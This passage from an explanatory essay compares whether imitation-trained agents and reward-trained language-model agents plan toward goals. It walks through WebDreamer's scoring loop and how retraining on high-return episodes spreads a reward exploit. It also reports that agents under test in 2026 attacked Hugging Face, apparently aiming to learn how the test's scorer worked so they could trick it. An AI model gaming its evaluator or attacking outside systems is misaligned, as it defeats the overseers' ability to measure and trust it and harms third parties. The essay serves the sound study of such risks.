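where r̂ is a predicted reward, v̂ is the predicted value of the final position, and γ determines how much later rewards count. The program examines promising continuations more often and uses the results to choose a move.

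MuZero clearly meets the strict definition of an optimizer. Its search and the formula for its objective are in the code, so researchers don't need probes to find them. If engineers removed the search and directly played the move the network gives the highest probability, the same weights would act without any visible planning, as Gato does. Researchers would then have to test the network to find out whether any planning remained.

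An agent with built-in planning may still pursue an unintended goal. Ngo and colleagues consider a planner with two learned parts, one that predicts events and one that predicts reward. If the reward predictor is biased, improving the event predictions can make matters worse, because the agent becomes more competent at reaching the wrong outcome.

A similar loop can surround a language model. WebDreamer, a system for operating websites, takes three candidate actions from the model, simulates each one three times, and scores every simulation ten times, giving 90 scores per decision. A simulated success scores 1, being on the right track scores 0.5, and anything else scores 0. WebDreamer then carries out the action with the highest average score. In the version built for *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026), one open model, Qwen3-VL-32B, proposes, simulates and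 scores the actions. The combined system is an optimizer even if the model never searches within a forward pass.

As that paper's title indicates, such agents gain little from simulating outcomes if they also have a tutorial. Like recordings, a tutorial contains the results of someone else's planning. Explicit search therefore doesn't necessarily make an agent much more capable, and an agent without it can do well by following a good plan it was given.

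Written reasoning is a less formal kind of loop. SIMA 2 can write text about what to do, which stays in its input for later steps. The Physical Intelligence model outputs its next subtask, such as picking up the coffee cup, before it generates a movement. These agents can continue a line of reasoning over many passes, whereas Gato had almost no room to store intermediate results. But the text may not control their actions. Researchers could check by replacing the written plan with a different one and seeing whether the agent follows the new one.

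### Exploration after offline training

Suppose an operator connects an offline-trained network to a live environment and lets it continue to learn. An agent that sought reward might try unfamiliar actions to find out what they do. Behavioral cloning doesn't train a network to explore for this purpose, because the network's outputs during offline training don't affect which data it receives, so choosing informative actions cannot lower its loss.

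*Safety considerations for online generative modeling* discusses the online decision transformer, a return-conditioned imitator that trains on recordings, then acts and adds its own episodes to the data. Its designers forced it to explore by requiring a minimum level of randomness in its actions. The post suggests that the network's imperfect imitation might provide enough variation by itself, much as an art student who copies great artists gradually develops a personal style.

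A commenter replied that neither this agent nor Gato explores as people do. People test particular ideas over many steps, while a noisy policy occasionally makes a random move. If reaching a hidden room takes eight unusual moves in a row, and the policy makes each one 10% of the time, it will find the room in about one in 100 million attempts. Requesting a high return may reduce exploration further, because high-scoring episodes usually show agents using what they already know.

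The argument allows for exceptions. Human writing contains many examples of people asking questions and trying things out, and a large enough network might learn to imitate that. The commenter also suggested labeling recorded agents as fast or slow learners, so that an operator could request a fast learner's behavior. These proposals are untested, but training on learning histories has already produced agents that improve over successive episodes.

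In the newer systems, much of the exploration still comes from outside the policy. Amin and colleagues use human corrections partly to overcome exploration problems, and a separate Gemini model gives SIMA 2 its tasks. Learning from practice therefore doesn't show that either policy looks for new data by itself.

The forum discussion also considered what would happen if such an agent stumbled on an exploit with a huge score. One side expected its behavior to change at once, because the network would learn that far higher returns are possible. The other side expected a gradual change, because the network imitates past episodes that reached the requested return. How quickly the behavior changes depends on the return the operator requests. If the operator requests the highest return on record, which came from the exploit, a network that imitated that episode perfectly would repeat the exploit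 immediately.

Suppose instead that the operator asks for a return in the top 5% of the last 10,000 episodes, of which one contains the exploit. A perfect imitator would use the exploit in

$$\frac{1}{500} = 0.2\%$$

of its next 10,000 episodes, or about 20 times. If those episodes replaced the old ones, the rate would rise to 4% in the next round, 80% in the one after that and 100% in the fourth. The author of the post proposed keeping half of the data human. In this example, that would reduce the second and third figures to 2% and 20%, but the exploit would still take over in the fourth round. Developers would have more time to notice it, provided they were looking for rare events.

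In this example, selecting high-return episodes and retraining the network on them creates optimization pressure that spreads the exploit. The network doesn't need to have a high score as its goal for this to happen. A pure imitator can therefore become part of a process that strongly selects for high reward, even without deliberate exploration.

### Language models trained on long tasks

Language models are the most important case because they differ from Gato in every feature except the basic network type. Their training still begins with imitation, mostly of text written by people who had goals. Developers then train them with reinforcement learning, increasingly on long tasks such as writing and testing software. Surrounding software lets them use tools and reread their own reasoning as they run.

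*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview since updated to cover Dreamer 4, compares that agent's training to a language model's. Both start with prediction on large datasets and continue with reward on generated sequences. The overview adds that a language model serves as both policy and world model, a double role that Gato was not trained for in control tasks.

Ngo and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning on many tasks will probably produce planning toward internally represented goals, because such planning is useful, especially on long tasks. Their position paper is about future systems, and its argument resembles the compression argument for Gato. Their argument is stronger because reinforcement learning directly rewards success and language models have far more room for intermediate reasoning than Gato. Language models also have more information about their own situation.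 When Ngo and colleagues tested an early version of GPT-4, it correctly answered 85% of their questions about matters such as its architecture and training.

The essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* predicts that developers will keep adding such features, because a system that can choose its own data, computations and actions will outperform one that only answers questions. Human review also limits speed. If it takes up half the time of every decision, faster software can at most double the overall speed. Critics reply that prediction on fixed data may still provide most of the intelligence, with only a thin layer of agency added. Even if so, WebDreamer shows that a thin layer is enough to give the whole system a goal.

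The essay also calls imitation a form of batch reinforcement learning. This label obscures the main difference between Gato and current language-model agents, which is that the current agents are trained on reward and Gato was not.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) infers from their messages and written reasoning that they mainly aimed to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Their behavior is much more direct evidence of goal pursuit than any robot's success rate, because they took steps that made sense only as means to a further end.

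Applying this finding to pure imitators would be a mistake. Reinforcement learning can teach an agent that passing a check brings reward, whereas a network like Gato receives no reward while it trains. The agents could also reason at length, use tools and exchange messages. METR did not investigate how their training had produced the behavior. Imitation may have contributed, since human text includes many accounts of people cheating on tests. Researchers could find out how much by running a model in the same loop before and after reinforcement learning, on tasks the earlier version can attempt competently.

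Evidence about imitators doesn't transfer to language-model agents either. If an imitation-trained robot reaches for where the soup used to be, that is no reason to expect a reward-trained language model to be equally rigid. The table compares the main types of system. In it, "loop" means what happens at run time unless the entry mentions retraining.

| System | Network | Training signal | Source of data | Loop | Evidence for goal pursuit |
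|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gato | Transformer | Cloning of filtered episodes | Mostly reward-trained agents | Carries out each sampled action | Weak: flexible skills, but no demonstrated planning |
| Guided diffusion planner | Diffusion model | Imitation, plus a return predictor | Fixed recordings | Steers plans toward high predicted return | Explicit objective, though luck can mislead it |
| Online decision transformer | Transformer | Imitation with a target return | Recordings, then its own episodes | Acts, then retrains | Retraining favors return, but exploration is forced |
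| π\*0.6 | Vision-language-action model | Imitation with labels based on reward | Demonstrations, practice and corrections | Outputs a subtask, then moves | Moderate: large gains, which better habits could explain |
| SIMA 2 | Gemini model | Supervised learning, then model-generated rewards | Mostly human play, then its own | Can reason in text before acting | Moderate: new skills and written plans |
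| Dreamer 4 | Transformer | Cloning, then reward in imagination | Fixed recordings of people | Follows a sequence of tasks set by researchers | Moderate: training favors outcomes, but search while acting is unproven |
| MuZero | Learned model, value and policy | Reward and its own search results | Its own play | Searches before each move | Direct: search and objective are in the code |
| WebDreamer | Language model | That of the underlying model | That of the underlying model | Simulates and scores candidate actions | Direct for the whole system, not for the model alone |
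| Current language-model agents | Mostly transformers | Imitation, then reward | Text, then their own attempts | Long runs with tools and written reasoning | Strong in some incidents, with unclear origins in training |
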